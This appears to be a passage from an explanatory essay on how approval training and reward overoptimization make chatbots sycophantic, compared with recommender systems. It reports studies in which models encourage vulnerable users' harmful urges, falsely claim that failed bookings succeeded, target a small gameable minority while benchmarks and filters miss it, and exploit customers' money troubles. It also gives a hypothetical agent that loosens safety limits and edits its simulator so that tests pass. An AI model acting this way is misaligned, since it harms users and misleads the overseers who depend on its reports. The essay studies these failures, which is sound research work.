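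Under weak training pressure, only average scores matter, so sycophancy rises if sycophantic replies score higher on average. Under strong pressure, a few very high scores can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every reply that corrects the user scores 1, while 99% of sycophantic replies score 0 and the other 1% score 6, for an average of 0.06. If 10% of replies are sycophantic at the start, training with pressure β = 0.5 lowers the share to about 7%, but training with β = 1 raises it to 17%. A developer who tested only the weaker setting would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

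Shapira and colleagues then trace the score gap back to the raters. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, sycophantic replies get the higher average score if and only if the average log-odds that raters prefer a sycophantic reply to a correcting one is positive. This average can be negative even when raters favour the sycophantic reply in most comparisons. For example, if that reply gets 60% of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten and 1% in the tenth, the average is slightly negative because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

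They also conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person may believe the mistake in the question. A thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating.

For prompts containing a user's mistake, one study generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. As the number of candidate replies grew, picking the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This supports the predicted direction, but the replies came from an unchanged model, so the test doesn't measure how fast the effect compounds. In a separate comparison, a model that had gone through approval training was more sycophantic than the version before it.

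Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting log(M₁/M₀)/β from the score of every sycophantic reply whenever that number is positive. This penalty is just large enough to keep sycophancy at its starting level. It requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that training against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors.

### How strong the effect is in practice

Real ratings favour agreement less than the 70% in the worked example. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much the replies in three datasets of human comparisons validated the user.

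| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% |

In the remaining comparisons, the two replies were equally agreeable. Excluding those ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52.5% in the third. At a 59% win rate, the trait in the worked example would take about 40 rounds instead of 20 to go from 0.1% to half of all replies, and at 52.5% it would take about 140.

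Much of this agreement is deserved because the user is often right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred reply in Chatbot Arena was still 23.4 percentage points more agreeable than the rejected one. In Community Alignment, the preferred reply was 2.3 points less agreeable. The size of the bias therefore depends on who rates the replies and what the developer asks them to judge.

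Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran the training loop on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with another language model as the judge. They chose values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, models whose scoring rules emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose rules played them down. Values chosen at random moved sycophancy in both directions. The 2.95-point difference is modest for a reward selected to produce it, though 1,000 steps on one small model may not represent a commercial training run.

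Other researchers doubt that most sycophancy begins with approval training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families at each stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the preference-trained versions. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

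The p(1 − p) factor may explain part of this result. On two of the benchmarks, the fine-tuned models already gave sycophantic replies between 74% and 92% of the time, which left little room for an increase. On the third, which tests whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, the fine-tuned rates were only 50% to 61%, but preference training still lowered the rate in two of the three families.

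Yang and colleagues note that much of the fine-tuning data came from more advanced models that had already gone through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that appears at the imitation stage may therefore be inherited from an earlier model's approval training, as the goblins were. They could not check this because the companies that built those models do not publish their training recipes.

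In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models for two kinds of sycophancy. Base models, which have learned only from existing text, already shifted their answers toward a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. All the later versions gave up correct answers more often than their base models did. Later training included supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so this result doesn't show that approval alone was responsible.

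### Feedback through the prompt

A company can also use clicks to change what a model writes without changing its weights. In *Generative Explore-Exploit* (2024), researchers at Amazon and LMU Munich did this for suggested questions, the kind a shopping site might show beside a product. They left the weights alone because repeatedly fine-tuning a large model was too expensive. GPT-4 wrote a pool of five questions on a topic, and simulated shoppers clicked on some of them. The system then dropped the question with the lowest click rate, and GPT-4 wrote replacements after reading the earlier questions. The researchers used one prompt to get new ideas and another to get questions similar to the most popular one.

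After 15 rounds, the average click rate had risen by more than 11 percentage points when all shoppers shared one interest, such as quality, and by more than 7 points when they had three different interests. Human judges preferred the final set to the first in 22 of 25 comparisons. All the clicks were simulated, so the tests do not show how large the gain would be with real shoppers.

In a variant of the method that used random click rates, the questions did not improve. Dropping the least-clicked question without showing GPT-4 the click rates produced most of the gain from doing both. The full method, which also used a separate prompt for new ideas, did significantly better than either of these two variants. A large part of the improvement therefore came from selection, and showing GPT-4 the click rates helped most when the system also kept looking for alternatives.

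Popular questions stay in the pool and influence the next ones, so the output can move well away from what the model would write without feedback. If misleading questions got more clicks, the same process could favour them. But each topic has its own pool, so a trick that works for cookware does not automatically appear in suggestions about television aerials. Every new topic starts from the same model, and the company can undo the changes to a topic by deleting its pool. Deleting the pool would no longer be enough if the company later fine-tuned a model on the winning questions.

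## Which system is optimized harder

Measured roughly by KL divergence, a large recommender selects at least as hard as the chatbots for which researchers have published numbers. This suggests that generators aren't more dangerous only because developers optimize them harder. Approval training does repeat its selection over many rounds, which lets small advantages compound, while a recommender chooses once from a list. But if harder optimization were the whole explanation, a developer could make a chatbot as safe as a video feed by training it less.

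### Selection in nats

OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* measures how much a system has optimized by its KL divergence from its starting distribution. If the system samples from that distribution but keeps only outputs in a subset with probability q, the divergence is −ln q nats, so a rarer subset means more optimization.

For a recommender, the natural baseline is a random draw from the catalogue, so q is the fraction of the catalogue it keeps. Each extra nat of optimization multiplies the c/q limit on harmful picks by e, or about 2.7. Showing only the top item from a million takes ln(10⁶), or about 13.8 nats.

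Best-of-n is the same operation applied to a model's replies, and it costs slightly less than ln n:

KL(best-of-n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the formula by giving each reply a rank v, the share of the model's replies that it outscores. For a random reply, v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n replies, its probability density is n × vⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over best-of-n replies, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times their average ln v. Their average ln v is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For large n, this is almost one nat less than ln n, because the best of n tries lands in the model's top 1/n only about 63% of the time.

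| Selection | Nats |
|---|---|
| Random pick from the top 1% of a catalogue | 4.6 |
| Best of 1,000 replies | 5.9 |
| Best of 60,000 replies | 10.0 |
| Top item from a million | 13.8 |
| Random pick from the top 20 of 100 million | 15.4 |
| Top item from a billion | 20.7 |

To match the recommender with a million items, a chatbot would have to write about 2.7 million replies to each question and keep the best. If many of those replies were identical, even that would not be enough. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) treats the formula for best-of-n's divergence as an upper bound that is exact only under some assumptions. For example, a model that always writes the same reply gains nothing from best-of-n, so its divergence is zero.

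Developers who want more optimization than best-of-n can supply with a reasonable amount of compute use reinforcement learning, the usual algorithm behind the training loop. OpenAI reported in 2022 that in tasks such as summarization it could typically reach about 10 nats this way before the true objective began to fall. That is well below 13.8 nats, though a current chatbot may go further.

However, part of the recommender's total comes from finding videos on the right topic and in the right language, whereas the chatbot's reference model already answers the question. Suppose one video in 10,000 is an English video about back pain. Narrowing a catalogue of a million to those 100 videos takes 9.2 nats, and choosing the top one takes another 4.6, which a chatbot would match with best-of-n at n = 270. In a catalogue of a billion, 100,000 videos would be on the topic, and choosing the top one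 would take 11.5 nats. So even after this correction, a very large recommender optimizes about as hard as OpenAI's reinforcement learning did.

### The rise and fall of the true score

The standard measurements of what happens as the number of nats increases come from a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. They replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. The gold model always labeled the higher-scoring reply the winner, so the labels contained no random noise. The language model that wrote the replies had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and had already learned from human demonstrations.

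Gao and colleagues optimized this language model against each proxy in two ways, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. They then fitted a curve to the gold score for each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves are:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The gold score starts at zero for the unoptimized model. The constants α and β differ by method and proxy. Roughly, α is how quickly the score improves at the start, and β is how quickly overoptimization reduces the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times as many nats. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the nats of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where the curve's slope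 is infinite.

The best-of-n curve also predicted new results well. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

One riddle from their tests, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows overoptimization in a single case. Out of 10 replies, a small proxy scored a sponge highest, and the gold model also gave it a good score. Out of 1,000, the proxy's top reply was a description of a tornado, which had almost four times the sponge's proxy score but a negative gold score. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than even the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic in this way, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

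Larger proxies were harder to exploit, with β falling smoothly as they grew. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training on four times as many fresh comparisons helped substantially, while repeating the same comparisons four times had no effect. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

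Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh labels during training. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance d into k stages adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. Recommenders already work roughly like this, since platforms keep retraining their rankers on new clicks. Fresh labels would not help with the errors that α reflects, such as ordinary noise, or with raters who approve of the wrong things.

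### Why nats don't compare across methods

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n, as measured by KL divergence, both to reach the same gold score and before the score fell. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy produced by the previous step. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

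Some of that movement is unrelated to the reward. The divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the average divergences at each piece of text, so 10 nats spread over a 300-piece reply is about 0.03 nats per piece. Slight changes in word choice throughout the reply could account for all 10 nats with little effect on its quality.

When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize. OpenAI made the same point, saying that "not all nats are equal".

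Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty on KL divergence. With it, the policy earned a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score. The penalty affected the gold score only in the way that stopping training early would. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

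Training without a separate reward model follows a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods. The share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones rose and then fell as the KL budget grew, and models with large budgets often did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, although model size had made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because in DPO the language model also serves as its own implicit reward model, so a small model has a poor proxy as well.

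Given these results, a recommender's 13.8 nats and a trained chatbot's 10 are only very loosely comparable. Comparing a recommender with best-of-n is sounder, because both score a fixed set of candidates and keep the best. Selection alone lowered the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A recommender that selects as hard on an equally bad proxy should have the same problem, within the limits of its catalogue.

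### How feedback limits the useful amount of optimization

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model optimization as a choice among replies whose true scores are independent random draws from a normal distribution. Whatever method the developer uses, the average gain in true score over the starting model is then at most:

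σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

- σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, so the formula measures the gain relative to how much replies differ in quality.
- K is the KL budget in nats.
- M is the number of pairwise comparisons in the feedback data.
- p is the share of all possible replies that would be relevant to a given prompt. It stands in for how well comparisons made on some prompts carry over to others.

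The smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) sets the limit. The largest of m draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average. A KL budget of K allows about as much selection as eᴷ draws, which gives σ√(2K). The feedback sets a separate limit, because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The developer learns nothing from the data about any other reply, so at best the developer picks the largest of about 2pM draws.

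For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the logarithm is 8.7, and the gain can't exceed 4.2σ. Increasing the KL budget beyond 8.7 nats doesn't raise that limit, and 1,000 times as many comparisons would raise it only to 5.6σ. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case in which the optimized policy comes within a constant factor of the limit, and they recommend increasing K as log(pM) grows.

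Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a setup like Gao and colleagues'. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. A fixed chatbot wrote 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts submitted to a public chatbot comparison site, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained each proxy on ten different amounts of data, from 600 comparisons upward. They then used it to select among 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it reached at any value of n.

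For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak score, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √log M curve explained between 97% and 99% for the larger proxies. When the researchers added realistic noise that flipped about a third of the labels, it explained about 95% or 96%. The evidence for the square root is weaker than these figures suggest, since log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better than √log M once the labels were noisy.

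On this evidence, optimizing against a reward model resembles picking from random draws, which is what a recommender does with its catalogue. But the experiment never trained a language model. Its second method, a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, only reweighted the same 8,192 replies, so the most demanding selection was best-of-8,192, or about 8 nats. The starting model had already written every reply that could be chosen, so the resemblance to selection was partly built in. The theory also treats each reply's score as independent of the others, whereas in real training a change that improves one reply carries over to the next batch, as when each batch varies around a more flattering average than the last.

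The gold scores of real replies were also not normally distributed, though the formula still fitted. The formula limits only the gain, not how far a bad proxy can push the true score below its starting value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an enormous proxy score with no real gain.

If the formula carries over to recommenders, it helps explain how they can select so hard. Suppose the service with a billion videos has logged reactions equivalent to 10 billion comparisons, and one video in 10,000 suits a given request. Then log(1 + 2pM) is about 14.5, more than the 11.5 nats the service uses to choose among relevant videos. But the true score in this calculation is the approval viewers would give, so no number of clicks will close the gap between approval and benefit.

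### When the space of outcomes is very large

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examines how bad the losses can get. In their model, a designer gives an agent a fixed proxy that scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses whatever maximizes the proxy.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two levels. The higher level is that of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower level is that of a superintelligent robot that competently maximizes an arbitrary score, such as the output of an untrained network applied to its camera images. It would rearrange the world to suit that score, regardless of what anyone wants. In this model,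 the danger comes from competence, and random or simple behaviour is safe.

Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the designer's real preferences to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ D / a

Here a is a capable agent's highest chance of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses. The first comes up heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with a much smaller probability, close to the average value of optimizing an arbitrary score. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the designer must then supply at least about 4 million bits. A comparison between two options conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least about 4 million comparisons.

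Dividing by a makes the requirement large because any one safe outcome may be out of reach, so the proxy must also rank the alternatives correctly. On average, the agent goes through about 1/a outcomes before finding one it can bring about. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs an energy grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer can forbid any one trick after spotting it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

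The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which groups of outcomes share the same value, and they argue that the requirement would often stay just as large. The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and they suggest continuing feedback as a remedy. They acknowledge that most known cases of agents exploiting a bad objective have been benign, and that a model whose weights no longer change is not explicitly optimizing anything when people use it. In their theory, some proxy with suitably limited optimization does better than the ignorant, harmless baseline, however few bits the designer can supply.

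The theorem's largest numbers don't apply to a single chatbot reply. A chatbot can write any given reply, just as a recommender can show any given video, so a is 1 in both cases. The requirement grows very large only if the company scores what happens afterwards, such as whether the user is still a customer next year. A recommender trained on such a score would face the same difficulty.

### What the same amount of optimization can reach

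Optimizing an arbitrary score is still a useful way to compare the two systems. If the video app replaced its ranking model with an untrained network, it would show the woman whichever video that network scored highest. The app would select as hard as before, at 13.8 nats for a million videos, and on average its choice would be no better or worse than a random one. If a company fully optimized a chatbot against an untrained network, the chatbot would stop answering her question and write whatever text scored highest, probably gibberish. The gibberish would be harmless, but the chatbot would have lost everything that made the reference model useful, while the recommender would still show videos that people made for other people.

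Real approval signals are much better than an arbitrary score, which makes their errors harder to spot. A reply that wins approval by flattering the woman is still fluent and on topic, and it doesn't have to match anything a person has written.

The catalogue also caps the recommender's optimization. Once it always shows the top item out of a million, it has used all 13.8 nats available and cannot select any harder. A generator has no comparable ceiling. Suppose the reference model's uncertainty averages half a nat for each piece of text. It would then write a typical 200-piece reply with a probability of roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰, and training it to write that reply every time would take about 100 nats. This figure shows how much more room the generator has for optimization, but it doesn't measure harm, since the reply could be perfectly good.

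The published figures therefore don't support the idea that generators are more dangerous because developers optimize them harder. Large recommenders already select at least as hard when measured in nats, though that measure is crude. The argument has to rest on what each system can reach with the same amount of optimization. With 13.8 nats, the recommender can show the woman the top video out of a million that people have made, while training can make a chatbot always give her a kind of reply that its reference model would have written once in a million attempts.

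## Writing for one user at a time

Training can also make a chatbot's reply depend on who is asking. The back-pain video had to attract enough viewers to repay its maker, so it addresses people with back pain in general. The chatbot writes for one reader and can use anything she has typed, including that she is training for a race with her sister and no longer trusts her doctor. The reply costs the company almost nothing to write, and nobody else sees it unless she shows them.

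Recommenders also personalize, as the reranking experiment with YouTube viewing records showed. But they can only match a person's weakness to an existing item. Human creators have little reason to make a video for one viewer, so no catalogue has one assuring this woman that her own doctor is wrong about her back.

Text written for one person may not persuade much better than text written for many. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experiments. In debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was as persuasive as people, and more persuasive when it had personal information about its opponent. Matz and colleagues found that personalized messages beat generic ones, while Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring political messages added little. But approval training can teach a model to tailor its replies even if tailoring has no large effect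 on people's opinions, as long as one kind of reply wins more thumbs-up from a certain kind of user.

### Why training rewards targeting

Williams and Carroll call users gameable if harmful or deceptive replies can win their approval. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are gameable. A helpful reply gets a thumbs-up from 90% of ordinary users and 50% of gameable ones. A harmful reply gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones. If the model gives everyone the helpful reply, its approval rate is 89.2%. If it gives everyone the harmful reply, the rate is 11.6%. If it gives the harmful reply only to gameable users and the helpful one to everyone else, the rate is 90.0%, the highest of the three.

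A system that had to give everyone the same reply would favour the harmful one only if more than two-thirds of its users were gameable. A system that can identify the gameable users gains from targeting them, however few there are. In this example, the developer would see average approval rise by less than a point. A recommender with both kinds of item in its catalogue has the same incentive.

A model's ability to target individuals also depends on who rates its replies. As Williams and Carroll point out, a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. A user who presses thumbs-up has often just described their own situation in the conversation, which gives the model information it could use to target them.

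### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams and Carroll tested the idea in 2024 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot model that had already been safety-trained. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, because users rarely compare two replies to the same question.

In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and a language model playing the user rated its replies. KTO then trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and the next round used the new version. Training continued until approval stopped rising. The conversations were one or two exchanges long and started from 128,000 different prompts written by another model.

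At first, the researchers made every simulated user gameable. They set up four kinds of conversation.

In the therapy conversations, users described a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them and gave advice on how to act on the urge.

In the booking conversations, a user asked for a flight or other reservation, but the booking software always returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by questioning the weather in New York.

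In the advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

In the political conversations, the model worked out the user's opinion from the question. It was already fairly sycophantic before training, and it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

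The original model had behaved almost entirely well, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme, even though KTO finds better replies only by random sampling. Training could apparently build on slight variations in acceptable replies, as in the example of the rare flattering trait. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

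### Two percent of users

Few real people would approve of a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs. Williams and Carroll therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mostly ordinary users, who approved of sound advice, and a minority of gameable ones. The gameable users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the ordinary users' descriptions suggested that they made their own decisions.

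When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm in that group and behaved properly with everyone else. When the researchers gave it two users who differed only in character, it encouraged one and gave the other appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions no longer said that the gameable users were gullible. The effect also showed little sign of weakening at even smaller shares.

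The researchers also let a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Williams and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, though they caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply. A developer who reads the reasoning may therefore miss the problem.

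### Benchmarks and safeguards

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Even when all users were gameable, training often did not change the models' scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Each benchmark uses the same questions for every model, and those questions seldom contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

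The researchers tried two safeguards. The first was to mix general safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. But they improved the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the model safer than it was.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot was harmful before training on the rest. The researchers tried four versions, including one that judged conversations against written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, a subtler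 behaviour that was hard for the judge to detect. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained.

### What the simulation can show

The main limitation is that language models played all the users. The researchers told the models how gameable users should react, and the simulated users may have reacted that way more consistently than real people would. Real users also give thumbs-up ratings less often and less regularly. Williams and Carroll call the advice setting unrealistic. They did not try the experiment on real people because repeated deployment would have been expensive and, with these topics, ethically doubtful.

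They argue that their conclusions need only a small minority of users to rate this way, which is plausible. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which approval training taught models to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions. That experiment used real human feedback, but it concerned general mistakes by raters, not targeting. The 2% result shows that the training method can find and exploit a small group, given consistent ratings and a cue in the prompt. It provides little evidence about how many such people use chatbots, and because the conversations were short, the effect of a longer training horizon is unclear.

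The closest study to a replication, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also used simulated users. Hu and colleagues generated 20,000 conversations between an assistant and a mix of ordinary and biased users, then trained the assistant on them. When 10% of the users were biased, the assistant became significantly less honest on tests that check whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. General tests did detect the damage in this case, but they measured honesty under pressure rather than sycophancy or toxicity, so the two studies do not conflict. Developers can't be sure whether general tests will reveal such harm.

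Jiang and colleagues tested whether current models use what people reveal about themselves, without any approval training. They had 15 models act as a company's chat assistant in 540 everyday situations, each with two options. They first recorded which option each model recommended, then told it to get the customer to choose the other. Each customer message came in two versions. For example, one said that money was extremely tight and the other said that it was not an issue.

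In one case, an airline customer asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' disclosed distress or money problems to do so. Across the nine open models, tight finances raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points over the matched messages, and distress raised it by 6.7. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to were exploited no more often than others, and those who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less often.

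These models tailored their writing to a person's weakness without being trained on clicks, so approval training would only have to reinforce the habit. The habit isn't inevitable, though, since GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than those who were not, and GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the company's option. The scenarios were artificial, and the study measured what the models wrote without testing whether anyone would follow the advice.

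### How people rated conversations with Claude

The best evidence from real use comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation might lead someone to believe something false, adopt a moral judgment that wasn't their own, or act against their values. To protect privacy, a language model rated each conversation from no risk to severe, and nobody read the originals.

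Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of conversations about software. Signs that the harm had happened were rarer. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a person had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% contained signs that a person had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted.

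Claude most often distorted users' views of reality by agreeing with what they already believed, and seldom by making things up outright. The beliefs were most often about what someone in the user's life thought or felt. In one group of severe cases, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, treating things like technical glitches and social media posts as proof that relatives or colleagues were plotting against the user. A recommender could show such a user videos about stalkers, but none of the videos would confirm that a specific colleague was one.

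About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and the risk was higher in conversations with more vulnerable people. Targeting would produce that pattern, but so would people in crisis asking more personal questions. The study did not separate these explanations by comparing Claude's replies to users who differed only in vulnerability.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of risk. The share was well below average when there were signs that a person had acted against their values or taken on a judgment that wasn't theirs, probably because these users often expressed regret. It was still above average when the person had adopted a false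 belief. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm only when the user has noticed it, and someone who now believes in a nonexistent plot has no reason to rate the conversation poorly.

These ratings don't show what training on them would do, and Anthropic's reward model was less biased than the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out risky replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected among them with a standard reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Stronger selection didn't reduce the share of risky replies or increase it much. By the formula for best-of-n, choosing the best of 32 replies applies at most about 2.5 nats of optimization, so the result may not hold for a full training run, which optimizes much harder.

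The ratings have other weaknesses. People chose whether to rate, they rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a blunter reply. The share of risky conversations rose during the year, but the researchers could not tell whether the model, the users or the people giving ratings had changed.

In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order and without labels, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third or so expected if they had no preference. In another part of the research, participants assigned a sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than those assigned a neutral one. Most people in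 the experiment therefore chose the kind of chatbot that may have been worse for them.

### Whether a chat is easier to check than a catalogue

Although only one person reads each chatbot reply, a single company's model writes them all, so the company can test the model before release with as many invented users as it likes. It can also change one detail about a user and see whether the reply changes, as in the experiments on gameable users and airline customers. A video platform can't do the same with its videos, because it can't ask creators to remake them for different viewers.

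The company also holds the logs, so it can check them for sycophancy. Anthropic used a classifier on conversations from March and April 2026 to measure how often Claude was sycophantic when people asked for personal guidance. Willison (2026) quotes rates of 9% overall, 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic (2026) reports that it prepared training data on relationship guidance for Opus 4.7, and that this model's rate of sycophancy on the subject was half that of Opus 4.6. The improvement carried over to other subjects.

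Anyone can see an item in a catalogue. A doctor can watch the hidden-cure video and rebut it, a journalist can quote it, and a regulator can look for the person who posted it. But each person's feed is about as private as a chat. The public can't see who watched the video or why the app showed it to them, which is why Milli and colleagues had to collect tweets through their participants' own browsers.

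Outsiders can also question a chatbot, but they will find targeted harm only if their prompts contain the right cues. Williams and Carroll conclude that a proper check must use the kinds of prompts the model met in training, which only the developer has. Random samples of real conversations would also work. At a rate of 0.076%, a sample of about 3,900 conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one severe case. Anthropic can easily draw that many, but an outside researcher usually can't draw any.

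Even the company sees conversations only indirectly if it protects its users' privacy. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a language model answers the researchers' questions about each conversation and groups the answers. Because no one can read the conversations, mistakes are hard to catch. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will find one even where there is none.

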